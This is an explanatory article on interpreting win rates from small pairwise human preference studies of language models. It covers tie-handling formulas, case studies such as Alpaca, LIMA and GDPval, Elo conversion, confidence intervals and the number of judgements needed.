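# Win rates from small pairwise human preference studies: what a near-50 percent result against a strong baseline can and cannot show

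## What is a pairwise human preference study, and what does a near-50 percent result look like?

A pairwise human preference study compares two sources of text, usually language models, by showing people an answer from each to the same request and asking which is better. Researchers repeat this over a set of requests, often about a hundred, and report the share of comparisons that the tested model won. Papers on new models and training methods often include such a study, often with a well-known strong model as the baseline. A result near 50 percent then means that people chose the tested model about as often as the baseline.

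### Language models, prompts and baselines

A language model is a program that continues text, or "a sentence completion engine", as Willison put it in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (March 2023). A model trained only to continue text can finish a recipe that someone has begun, but it may answer a request for a recipe with more requests. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. When the examples are requests paired with good answers, this is called instruction tuning, and it makes a large difference. *Self-Instruct* (2022), a paper on producing such examples automatically, reports that without instruction tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3 usually gave irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should.

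A prompt is the text a user gives a model. The baseline is the model or person whose answers are compared with the tested model's. An item is one prompt and the two answers to it. A judgement is one annotator's verdict on one item, either a win, a tie or a loss for the tested model.

### Why compare in pairs

A request for an email turning down a job offer has no answer key, unlike a multiple-choice question or an arithmetic problem, because two good emails may hardly share a sentence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for which researchers gathered 31,250 human annotations of open-ended answers, assumes that several responses to one prompt may be equally valid.

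An older workaround scores each answer by its similarity to a reference answer written by a person. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) lists the usual measures: F1 and ROUGE count shared words, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) surveyed two decades of criticism of such scores in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. They concluded that comparison with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended, and that the measures favor surface similarity over meaning.

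People can also grade each answer separately. *Self-Instruct* used four grades, from "valid and satisfying" down to irrelevant or invalid. Its two graders agreed on their standards beforehand but still reached only moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Consistent grading is harder with a crowd. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a public website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous models and vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes. The team thought it unlikely that so many people could be held to one grading standard, so it asked them only which answer was better.

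A pairwise comparison doesn't measure absolute quality, so two models can split the votes evenly whether both are excellent or both are poor. Chiang and colleagues gave voters a "both are bad" button as well as one for a tie.

### One study, step by step

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described a small study of this kind in unusual detail. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), to write machine learning research proposals. The baseline was indirectly human work, because another language model had rewritten published papers as proposals in the same five-part format.

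They sampled 60 research questions from a quality-filtered portion of an 819-question test set. Of these, 42 concerned language and 18 concerned images or mixed media. For each question, they paired one proposal from their model with the one derived from the published paper. They dropped any pair in which either proposal lacked a section, and removed the model's reasoning from its output so that annotators saw only the finished proposal.

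Next they hid the source of each proposal. Annotators saw "Proposal A" and "Proposal B" side by side, and the software randomly chose which proposal went on which side for each pair. Some people tend to prefer whatever is on the left, and random placement keeps that tendency from favouring either source. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), annotators compared answers to 60 scenarios in a spreadsheet, and the researchers kept the key linking A and B to the systems in a private file, which they used only after the annotators had finished. Even without labels, an answer can reveal its source, so Chiang and colleagues filter out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appears.

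Three graduate students from a pool of eleven, all with conference reviewing experience, judged each pair. They answered three questions by choosing A, B or a tie: which proposal was technically sounder, which was more exciting, and which they would advance to a serious research project if they could advance only one.

Wang and colleagues took the majority verdict on each pair and treated a three-way split as a tie. On the overall question, the model had 25 wins, 10 ties and 25 losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of (25 + 5) / 60, or 50.0 percent. They reported a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the data) of 37.7 to 62.3 percent, and called the model "competitive" with the human-derived proposals.

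Studies of this size are still common. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a blinded check of 150 pairs by three internally recruited annotators. The paper states that the check was not intended to be statistically powered, meaning large enough to detect a difference reliably.

### The observed and the true win rate

The 50.0 percent is an observed win rate, based on eleven students' judgments of 60 pairs. Readers usually care about the true win rate, which is the rate that unlimited prompts and annotators of the same kind would give. Chiang and colleagues likewise define the win rate as the probability that a person shown the two models' answers prefers one of them, and they estimate it from a sample of votes. For tests with an answer key, *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the test's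 questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and each needs its own uncertainty calculation.

The phrase "of the same kind" matters in that definition because a model's true win rate depends partly on the mix of prompts. If a model wins 60 percent of comparisons on emails and 40 percent on computer code, its true win rate is 50 percent on a set split evenly between the two and 56 percent on a set with four emails to every coding task.

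The instructions also matter. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories and could not declare a tie.

That 2026 study included 20 pairs of stories comparing DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, with the related model DeepSeek-V3. The same students judged the same pairs on both emotion and engagement. They chose R1's story as the one that provoked more emotion in 61.4 percent of judgements, but as the more engaging one in 39.3 percent.

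Annotators differ even when they are asked the same question. Across all 60 pairs, one of the seven students preferred the reasoning model's story 80 percent of the time and another 36.7 percent. These were the highest and lowest rates, about 43 points apart. Chance explains part of that gap, but if all seven students had shared the same taste, it would typically have been about 17 points. A study that used only one of these two students as its judge would have found either a clear win or a loss for the reasoning model, depending on which student it used.

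Larger samples show the same dependence. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A true win rate therefore depends on the populations of prompts and judges and on the question asked, as well as on the two models.

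### The Alpaca evaluation of March 2023

The best-known near-even result comes from Stanford. Early in 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could fine-tune themselves. LLaMA had not been tuned to follow instructions, which Willison considered its biggest weakness. Most models that followed instructions well, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, were proprietary. Users reached them through a company's service, and the company disclosed neither the weights nor the training data.

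Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, in *Alpaca*, set out to give academic researchers a comparable model. They started with 175 instructions and answers that the *Self-Instruct* team had written by hand, and used text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples from them for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100 at most cloud providers. They then used text-davinci-003 as the baseline as well.

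The Alpaca team took its prompts from the *Self-Instruct* evaluation set, which has 252 instructions modelled on what users might want, such as help with email, social media, entertainment or programming. Five student authors on the team compared the answers blind. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89, so Alpaca won 50.3 percent of the 179 comparisons that were not ties.

Taori and colleagues concluded that the two models had "very similar performance" and wrote that this surprised them, given how small Alpaca was and how little data it had needed. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card*, a short technical description published with the code, reports that the judges found Alpaca "on par" with the baseline.

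The Alpaca researchers labeled their evaluation "preliminary", acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity, and put a demo online so that others could try the model. They reported that Alpaca seemed to state falsehoods more often than text-davinci-003 did, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They listed more rigorous evaluation first among their future work. In the model card, they added that they had fine-tuned only one model at each size, so they had little idea how much the results would vary if they trained again.

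Taori and colleagues also do not mention ties in the announcement. If each prompt was judged at most once, 73 of the 252 have no reported result; those may have been ties, or the judges may have covered only part of the set. Taori and colleagues do not state what question the judges answered or whether two judges ever saw the same item. They give no figure for agreement between judges, although the *Self-Instruct* team had published one for its own ratings on these prompts. They also give no confidence interval, which would run from about 43 to 58 percent if the 179 judgements are treated as independent. The judges had built one of the two models, so they might have recognised its answers even with the names hidden. Taori and colleagues seem not to have published a fuller account. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how openly developers document their models, found neither a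 preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper.

### Three readings of 90 against 89

A score like Alpaca's invites three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One interpretation of a near-50 percent result is that the models are equal, which is how Taori and colleagues describe theirs. This means that the true win rate is close to 50 percent for a stated population of prompts and judges. Equal models would tend to produce an observed score near 50 percent, but somewhat unequal models often will too. The claim also may not hold for other prompts or judges. On *AlpacaEval*, a later ranking with GPT-4 as the judge, Alpaca 7B had a win rate of only 26.5 percent against the same baseline.

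A more modest claim is that the study did not distinguish between the models. Five judges made 179 decisive judgements, with no clear winner. This could be because the models were alike or because the study was too small to reveal the difference.

The boldest claim drawn from an even score is that the training method works. A 2023 forum post that shared the announcement, also titled *Alpaca*, gives an example. Its author noted that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, while Alpaca had learned only by imitating examples. The even score seemed to the author to confirm a suspicion that the reinforcement step helps but "is not essential". That claim about causes could be false even if the two models were exactly equal in quality, because they also differed in their underlying model and training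 data, and Alpaca's examples came from a model that had itself been through the reinforcement step.

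## How are judgements turned into a win rate, and how much do ties change it?

A pairwise study produces three counts: the tested model's wins (W), ties (T) and losses (L). Researchers combine these into one percentage in at least three ways and often call any of the results the win rate. The 50.0 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for their proposal-writing model counts a tie as half a win, while Alpaca's 50.3 percent leaves ties out. The choice of method can change a published result by almost 20 percentage points.

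### Three formulas

The decisive win rate, W / (W + L), excludes ties. The half-tie win rate, (W + T/2) / (W + T + L), counts each tie as half a win for each model. The win-or-tie rate, (W + T) / (W + T + L), counts each tie as a full win for the tested model.

Suppose a model has 30 wins, 30 ties and 40 losses.

| Formula | Tested model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 30/70 = 42.9% | 40/70 = 57.1% |
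| Half-tie | 45/100 = 45% | 55/100 = 55% |
| Win-or-tie | 60/100 = 60% | 70/100 = 70% |

The tested model's win-or-tie rate is 60 percent, even though it lost more often than it won. The baseline's rate on the same judgements is 70 percent. The two rates add up to 130 percent because the 30 ties count for both models. Both models score above 50 percent whenever neither wins half of the comparisons outright. Two evenly matched models that tied 30 percent of the time would each score 65 percent, not 50.

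The formulas differ in how they, in effect, divide the 30 ties between the two models. The half-tie formula gives 15 to each. Dropping the ties has the same effect as dividing them in the 30-to-40 ratio of the decisive judgements, with about 13 going to the tested model and 17 to the baseline. The win-or-tie formula gives all 30 to the tested model.

The decisive and half-tie rates always put the same model ahead, since both exceed 50 percent exactly when W is larger than L. Ties bring the half-tie rate closer to 50 percent. Its distance from 50 equals the decisive rate's distance multiplied by the share of judgements that are not ties, which here is 7.1 × 0.7 = 5 points. A model that wins 60 percent of decisive judgements has a half-tie rate of 59 percent if a tenth of all judgements are ties, 55 percent if half are, and 52 percent if four fifths are. Readers therefore need the counts of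 wins, losses and ties to tell whether a half-tie rate of 52 percent came from annotators who split almost evenly or from annotators who mostly saw no difference but clearly favoured one model when they did.

Alpaca's missing counts matter for the same reason. If the 73 prompts without a reported result were all ties, Alpaca won or tied on 65 percent of the prompts and text-davinci-003 on 64 percent.

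### LIMA's 43 percent

The abstract of *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a win-or-tie rate. LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples without reinforcement learning. People found its responses "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 43 percent of cases. Zhou, Liu and colleagues took this and similar results as strong support for their view of how much fine-tuning needs to do.

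The study used 300 test prompts. Seventy came from a question forum on Reddit, and some of the paper's authors wrote the other 230. Each model gave one response per prompt, and crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside one baseline's, without names and in random order. Before the study, the researchers screened the workers and kept those whose answers agreed best. Workers could mark one response as "significantly better" or choose "Neither is significantly better".

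The paper charts wins, ties and losses against five baselines, so the other rates can be calculated. All figures below are percentages.

| Baseline | LIMA's wins / ties / losses | LIMA, decisive | LIMA, half-tie | LIMA, win-or-tie | Baseline, win-or-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 24.0 | 30.5 | 43 | 82 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 30.8 | 35.0 | 46 | 76 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 58 | 67 |
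| text-davinci-003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 65 | 56 |
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 74 | 47 |

LIMA lost to GPT-4 more than three times as often as it won, although its score of 43 percent suggests a narrow defeat. The same formula gives 82 percent for GPT-4. The Bard comparison is more misleading, because LIMA's 58 percent looks like a win even though Bard, a Google chatbot of the time, scored 67 percent on the same measure and won more of the decisive judgements. Zhou and colleagues printed the full split and stated that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard, but a reader who saw only the abstract would have had a rosier picture.

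Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the same pairs under the same instructions. It gave LIMA 19 percent wins, 15 percent ties and 66 percent losses against GPT-4 itself. The decisive rate is 22.4 percent, close to the crowd workers' 24.0, but the win-or-tie rate is 34 percent, nine points below theirs. Most of that difference comes from how readily each judge declared a tie rather than from which model each preferred.

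A 2023 forum post, *MetaAI*, criticised the abstract for lumping "equivalent" together with "preferred". Its author also pointed out that choosing a tie did not mean that a worker found the answers equal, since there was no option for a mild preference. The author estimated the results without a tie option by assuming that strength of preference follows a bell curve and that workers declared a winner only when their preference passed some threshold in either direction. Under those assumptions, LIMA would have won 29 percent of comparisons against GPT-4. This is closer to the half-tie rate of 30.5 percent than to the decisive rate of 24 percent, because weak preferences divide more evenly than strong ones. The bell curve is a guess, but the direction of the correction seems right.

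Giving partial credit for ties also raises the score for agreement between annotators. On 50 shared items, Zhou and colleagues gave one point when two annotators agreed, half a point when exactly one of them chose a tie, and nothing otherwise. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82 percent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because an annotator who chose a tie every time would score about 62 percent if a quarter of the other annotator's answers were ties.

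### GDPval, where the baseline is a professional

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used pairwise comparison in *GDPval* to test whether models can produce the work of human professionals. The OpenAI researchers recruited people from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to write tasks based on their real work, such as producing a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use 220 of them. Other experts in the same occupation then read each task and ranked unlabelled deliverables, some from models and some from a professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's Grok occasionally named itself in its work.

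On the headline measure, the win-or-tie rate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its deliverables rated as good as the professional's or better. The paper describes models as "beginning to approach parity" with experts. But the professional won the other 52.4 percent of comparisons outright, so the model was further behind than the 2.4-point shortfall from 50 percent would imply, and the gap widens as the share of ties grows.

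The project did not always distinguish clearly between wins and ties. An appendix on cost savings lists a "win rate" of 39.0 percent for GPT-5, defined as how often experts rated the model's work better. OpenAI later published GPT-5 scores of 38.8 percent for wins or ties and 35.5 percent for wins alone. The 39.0 percent therefore looks like a win-or-tie rate that the appendix defined incorrectly, though the two sets of scores may come from different gradings.

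Those later scores appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), which separates wins from ties in an appendix. The table below shows them as percentages. The first, second and last columns of figures are OpenAI's, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Half-tie | Decisive | "No ties" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 3.3 | 37.2 | 36.7 | 37.1 |
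| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 60.0 | 14.1 | 67.1 | 69.8 | 67.6 |

The announcement led with a 70.9 percent win-or-tie rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking and described it as OpenAI's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". Expert graders preferred the model's work in 49.8 percent of comparisons and the professionals' work in 29.1 percent, and the remaining 21.1 percent were ties. Counting those ties for the professionals gives them a win-or-tie rate of 50.2 percent, so both sides scored above half on the headline measure. Of the 32.1 points gained since GPT-5, 14.3 came from additional wins and 17.8 from additional ties.

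OpenAI doesn't define the label "no ties". It may refer to judgements in which the experts had to choose a winner. The numbers fit that reading because the "no ties" figure in each row is within a point of the half-tie rate, as it would be if experts who had called a tie split about evenly when made to choose. The "no ties" figures match the decisive rate less closely, differing from it by about two points for both GPT-5.2 models. If this reading is correct, it is modest evidence that counting a tie as half a win is sensible.

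More recent scores don't separate wins from ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1 percent of comparisons, so it must have won more than it lost unless about 70 percent were ties. Ties matter more for Gemini, which lost 32.7 percent. It would only be level with the professionals if 34.6 percent of its comparisons were ties, a share well above GPT-5.2's but within the range seen elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, is more cautious. Its default chart shows the win rate from the public leaderboard, and readers can switch to wins plus ties where the data include it.

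A *GDPval* poster for the 2026 ICLR conference compares a top score of roughly 74 percent wins plus ties with a "50% parity line". That line is too low for this measure, because evenly matched competitors score 50 percent plus half the tie share. This is about 57 percent at GPT-5.2 Pro's tie rate and 60.5 percent at GPT-5.2 Thinking's.

The win-or-tie rate is still a reasonable measure for an employer who wants to know whether a model's report could replace a competent professional's, since the model's report may not need to be better. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, applies this reasoning by counting a task's full dollar value for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss. The case is weaker when the baseline is another model, because two poor answers can also tie. If a study counts "both are bad" as a tie, the win-or-tie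 rate credits the tested model for a bad answer.

### What does a tie mean?

In chess ratings, a draw counts as evidence that two players are equally good, so when a weaker player draws with a stronger one, the weaker player's rating rises and the stronger player's falls. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same reasoning holds for ties between language models. It used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, the largest with 106,000 votes on 55 models. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes in each set were ties.

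They first replayed the votes in order, using the models' current ratings to predict each outcome, including ties, and then repeated this without updating the ratings after ties. Average accuracy rose slightly in the second run under all four rating systems they tried, by between 0.5 and 3 percent in relative terms. It should have fallen if ties carried good information about the models. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain did not come just from using less data.

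Next they sampled 3,000 votes from the largest set and had GPT-4.1 grade each question from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. For each grade they calculated a risk ratio, which is the probability of a tie on questions with that grade divided by the probability on all other questions. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.37 for questions with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 for those with a subjectivity of 0. If 35 percent of votes on other questions were ties, a ratio of 1.37 would mean 48 percent on the easiest ones. Most other grades showed no clear difference, although the most subjective questions produced fewer ties.

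How close the two models' ratings were mattered much less. Across all 106,000 votes, the ratio stayed close to 1 for nearly every size of rating gap. Ties became somewhat rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where the ratios were between 0.89 and 0.96.

A likely explanation is that almost any model can answer an easy factual question, such as naming the capital of France, so the vote is a tie whichever two models are compared. The evidence is limited because a language model supplied the grades, the effects appear mainly at the ends of the scales, and ratios near 1.4 leave most ties unexplained. The finding is still a problem for small studies, because the researchers choose the prompts. Adding easy factual questions will tend to produce more ties, which raises both models' win-or-tie rates and moves the half-tie rate towards 50 percent without any change in the models.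 A high tie count therefore can't replace a proper test of equality.

### Several judgements on one item

Some ties come from how judgements are combined rather than from an annotator choosing a tie. Many studies collect more than one judgement per item. Researchers can pool these judgements and count each one separately, or take the majority verdict for each item and count items.

Pooling estimates how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the tested model on a random prompt, which is the true win rate as used so far. A majority vote estimates the share of prompts on which most of a panel would prefer it. The two methods can favour different models because a majority vote counts a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous judgement. Suppose three annotators judge each of 100 prompts, with no ties. On 60 prompts, two of the three prefer the tested model, and on the other 40, all three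 prefer the baseline. Pooling gives the tested model 120 of 300 judgements, or 40 percent, but it wins the majority vote on 60 percent of prompts.

Majority votes also exaggerate a small, consistent lead. If every annotator independently has a 55 percent chance of preferring the tested model on every item, pooling the judgements gives a win rate of 55 percent on average. Taking the majority of three annotators gives 57.5 percent, and the majority of nine gives 62.1 percent. Two studies with the same models, prompts and kind of annotator could therefore get different win rates only because one had larger panels. Real items vary, so the effect will usually be less regular than this.

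When annotators can choose a tie, majority voting can increase the share of ties. The model in the earlier example had 30 percent wins, 30 percent ties and 40 percent losses. If three annotators judge each item independently with those chances, at least two choose a tie on 21.6 percent of items. On another 21.6 percent, one annotator votes for each model and the third chooses a tie. If researchers record these splits as ties, as Wang and colleagues did, the tie share rises from 30 to 43.2 percent, while wins fall to 21.6 percent and losses to 35.2 percent. The win-or-tie rate rises from 60 to 64.8 percent, but the decisive rate falls from 42.9 to 38.0 percent. Half of the recorded ties are then items on which all three annotators disagreed, rather than items that most of them judged equal.

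Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model for each task and had three experts grade each output, which gave nine judgements per task and 1,980 per model across 220 tasks. Pairs of experts agreed 71 percent of the time, so many tasks must have had mixed verdicts. The paper reports that 47.6 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables were level or ahead, then says models were level or ahead on "just over half the tasks". Counting by task could explain the gap, or the two sentences may be inconsistent.

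Pooling all the judgements is usually the better default, because a narrow split on an item still counts as narrow, and the result is what most readers understand by a win rate. If some items have more judgements than others, averaging within each item first keeps those items from dominating. Nine judgements on one item provide less information than nine judgements on separate items, so a pooled total can make a study look larger than it is.

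### From win rates to ratings

Public leaderboards often replace win rates with ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Tang and colleagues give the standard formula for the expected score p of a model rated D points above its opponent:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving for D turns a win rate into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 50 percent corresponds to an Elo rating difference of 0 points, 55 percent to 35, 60 percent to about 70, and 75 percent to about 191.

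The treatment of ties also changes the rating gap. The model with 30 wins, 30 ties and 40 losses is 50 points behind the baseline by its decisive rate and 35 behind by its half-tie rate. Its win-or-tie rate would put it 70 points ahead, but that conversion is invalid because the formula needs the two models' rates to add up to 100 percent. Elo scores a draw as half a win, so the half-tie rate is the natural one to convert. The decisive rate suits a rating system that skips ties, which Tang and colleagues' results favour.

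The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a gap in leaderboard points into an expected win rate. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, rates models on GDPval's tasks. In April it put GPT-5.5 about 30 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and about 470 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives GPT-5.5 expected win rates of 54 and 94 percent against them. On a later version, the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The ten-point gap between first and third place gives Claude Opus 5.5 an expected win rate of 51.4 percent against Kimi K3.1 Pro.

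## How uncertain is a win rate measured on about 100 items?

Fifty wins in 100 decisive judgements give a win rate with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 60 percent. This interval is valid only if the judgements are independent, and it can be twice as wide when a handful of annotators supply all of them.

### From one judgement to an interval

Score each decisive judgement as 1 if the tested model wins and 0 if it loses. With a true win rate of p, the scores average p. A score lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², and this simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent judgements add up, so the number of wins in n judgements has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of wins by n gives the win rate and divides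 the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed and the true win rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the study were repeated many times, the observed win rates would form roughly a bell curve around the true rate, with 95 percent of them within 1.96 standard errors. The simplest 95 percent confidence interval is therefore the observed rate plus or minus 9.8 points (1.96 × 5), which is 40.2 to 59.8 percent for an observed rate of 50 percent. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many judgements, and an interval of plus or minus one point would take almost 10,000.

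The simple interval uses a standard error computed from the observed rate, because the true rate is unknown. Wilson's interval, from 1927, computes a standard error for each possible true rate and includes every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the probabilities of each number of wins instead of a bell curve approximation. The table compares all three, in percent.

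| Interval | 50 wins in 100 | Alpaca, 90 in 179 | 9 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.2 to 59.8 | 43.0 to 57.6 | 71.4 to 108.6 |
| Wilson | 40.4 to 59.6 | 43.0 to 57.5 | 59.6 to 98.2 |
| Exact | 39.8 to 60.2 | 42.7 to 57.8 | 55.5 to 99.7 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued against the simple interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve.) They simulated evaluations with true success rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 percent, then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 observations, the simple 95 percent interval contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For 50 wins in 100, the two match to the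 first decimal place.

Their 92.5 percent is an average over all true rates, and most of the shortfall comes from rates near 0 and 100. If the true rate is 50 percent, the simple and Wilson intervals for 100 judgements both contain it whenever the tested model wins between 41 and 59 times, which happens 94.3 percent of the time. The choice between the two intervals therefore hardly matters for a near-even overall score.

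The choice between the simple interval and Wilson's matters more when researchers break the result down into subgroups. Suppose the 100 prompts include 10 on computer code and the tested model wins 9 of them. The simple interval runs past 108 percent, which is impossible. If the model wins all 10, the simple interval shrinks to a single point at 100 percent, as if there were no uncertainty, while Wilson's runs from 72 to 100 percent. Wilson's interval is better, but it is still wide for a small subgroup. Ten wins in 20 give a range of 30 to 70 percent, so a subgroup of that size will rarely show whether two models are close.

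Counting each tie as half a win narrows the interval around a win rate but doesn't make a difference between the models easier to detect. Suppose 100 judgements contain 35 wins, 30 ties and 35 losses. The simple interval is 38.3 to 61.7 percent for the decisive rate, which leaves out ties, and 41.8 to 58.2 percent for the half-tie rate. The second interval is narrower by a factor of 0.7, but ties shrink the half-tie rate's distance from 50 percent by the same factor. Wang and colleagues reported an interval of 37.7 to 62.3 percent for their proposal-writing model, which is Wilson's interval for 30 wins in 60 with no ties. Allowing for their 10 ties would narrow it slightly, to about 38.4 to 61.6 percent.

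### What can 100 judgements detect?

A significance test compares the observed result with what equal models would produce. With 100 decisive judgements, two equal models would give a split of 61 to 39 or wider, in either direction, in 3.5 percent of studies, and 60 to 40 or wider in 5.7 percent. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, the tested model therefore needs at least 61 wins to be significantly better than the baseline.

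Power is the probability of getting such a result when the models differ. The table gives the power for 100 independent decisive judgements, and the probability of a score that most readers would call even.

| True win rate | Significant difference | Between 45 and 55 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5% (false alarm) | 73% |
| 55% | 13% | 52% |
| 60% | 46% | 18% |
| 65% | 83% | 2% |
| 70% | 98% | under 1% |

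If people prefer a model to the baseline 55 percent of the time, about half of all 100-judgement studies would show the two as roughly even, and only about one in eight would detect the model's lead. If the true rate is 60 percent, about half would detect it. A near-even score is therefore decent evidence against a large gap, but weak evidence about gaps of around five points. Showing that the gap is small enough to ignore requires an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

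Significant results from underpowered experiments also tend to exaggerate the true difference, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explained in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. If the true win rate is 55 percent, a model tested on 100 judgements must win at least 61 for its lead to be significant. The study would then report a lead of at least 11 points over 50 percent, when the true lead is 5. The problem grows as samples shrink and become less likely to detect a real difference. In the paper's illustration, 65 percent of people prefer one system. A sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80 percent of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30 percent of the time.

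### How many judgements would be enough?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of decisive judgements needed to detect a preference gap with 90 percent power:

n ≈ 2.63 / gap²

The gap is a fraction, so five points is 0.05. The constant 2.63 comes from the standard error, which is about 0.5/√n when the win rate is near 50 percent. An observed rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent to count as significant. For 90 percent of studies to reach significance, the true rate must be another 1.282 standard errors away. The gap must therefore equal 3.242 × 0.5/√n, and solving for n gives 2.63 divided by the squared gap. For 80 percent power, a common minimum, the constant is 1.96.

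| True win rate | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

The formula can also be solved for the win rate. With 100 decisive judgements, a study has 90 percent power to detect a difference from 50 percent only if the true win rate is at least 66 percent or at most 34 percent. With Alpaca's 179 judgements, the thresholds are 62 and 38 percent.

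Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. He kept the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. In six of them, or 17.6 percent, the preference gap was 10 points or less. The median gap among those six was 7.2 points, which would take about 506 decisive votes to detect reliably. People also declared more ties when the models were close, with a median of 21.1 percent in the close pairs against 11.4 percent across all 34. At that rate, 506 decisive votes would require about 640 votes in total. (Tang and colleagues found little such effect in a much larger set of Arena votes, so the pattern may not hold beyond Lee's 34 pairs.)

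Lee says in his abstract that most comparisons have small gaps and need far more judgements than researchers usually collect. His Arena figures support only a narrower claim, because the median gap across all 34 pairs was 32 points, which 26 votes are enough to detect. Lee attributes the wide gaps to selection, since pairs with a clear difference tended to attract more votes. Six close pairs are also too few to infer much about how common such pairs are.

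He found a larger share of close contests on BigCodeArena, where voters compare programs and can run them. Of 66 pairs, 27 had gaps of 10 points or less, with a median of 4.9 points, which implies a need for 1,364 votes. However, he included pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes. With 10 votes, two equal models would show a gap of more than 10 points about a third of the time, so he probably left some truly close pairs out of his count.

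If a model scores near 50 percent against a strong baseline, any difference between the two is probably small. Lee's figures for close pairs, which range from several hundred judgements to well over a thousand, are therefore more relevant than how common close contests are in general.

### The trouble with planning from a pilot

The formula needs a preference gap, which researchers don't know before the study. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In his example, a model wins 56 percent of 50 pilot judgements, so the gap is 0.06 and the formula gives 731 judgements for the full study.

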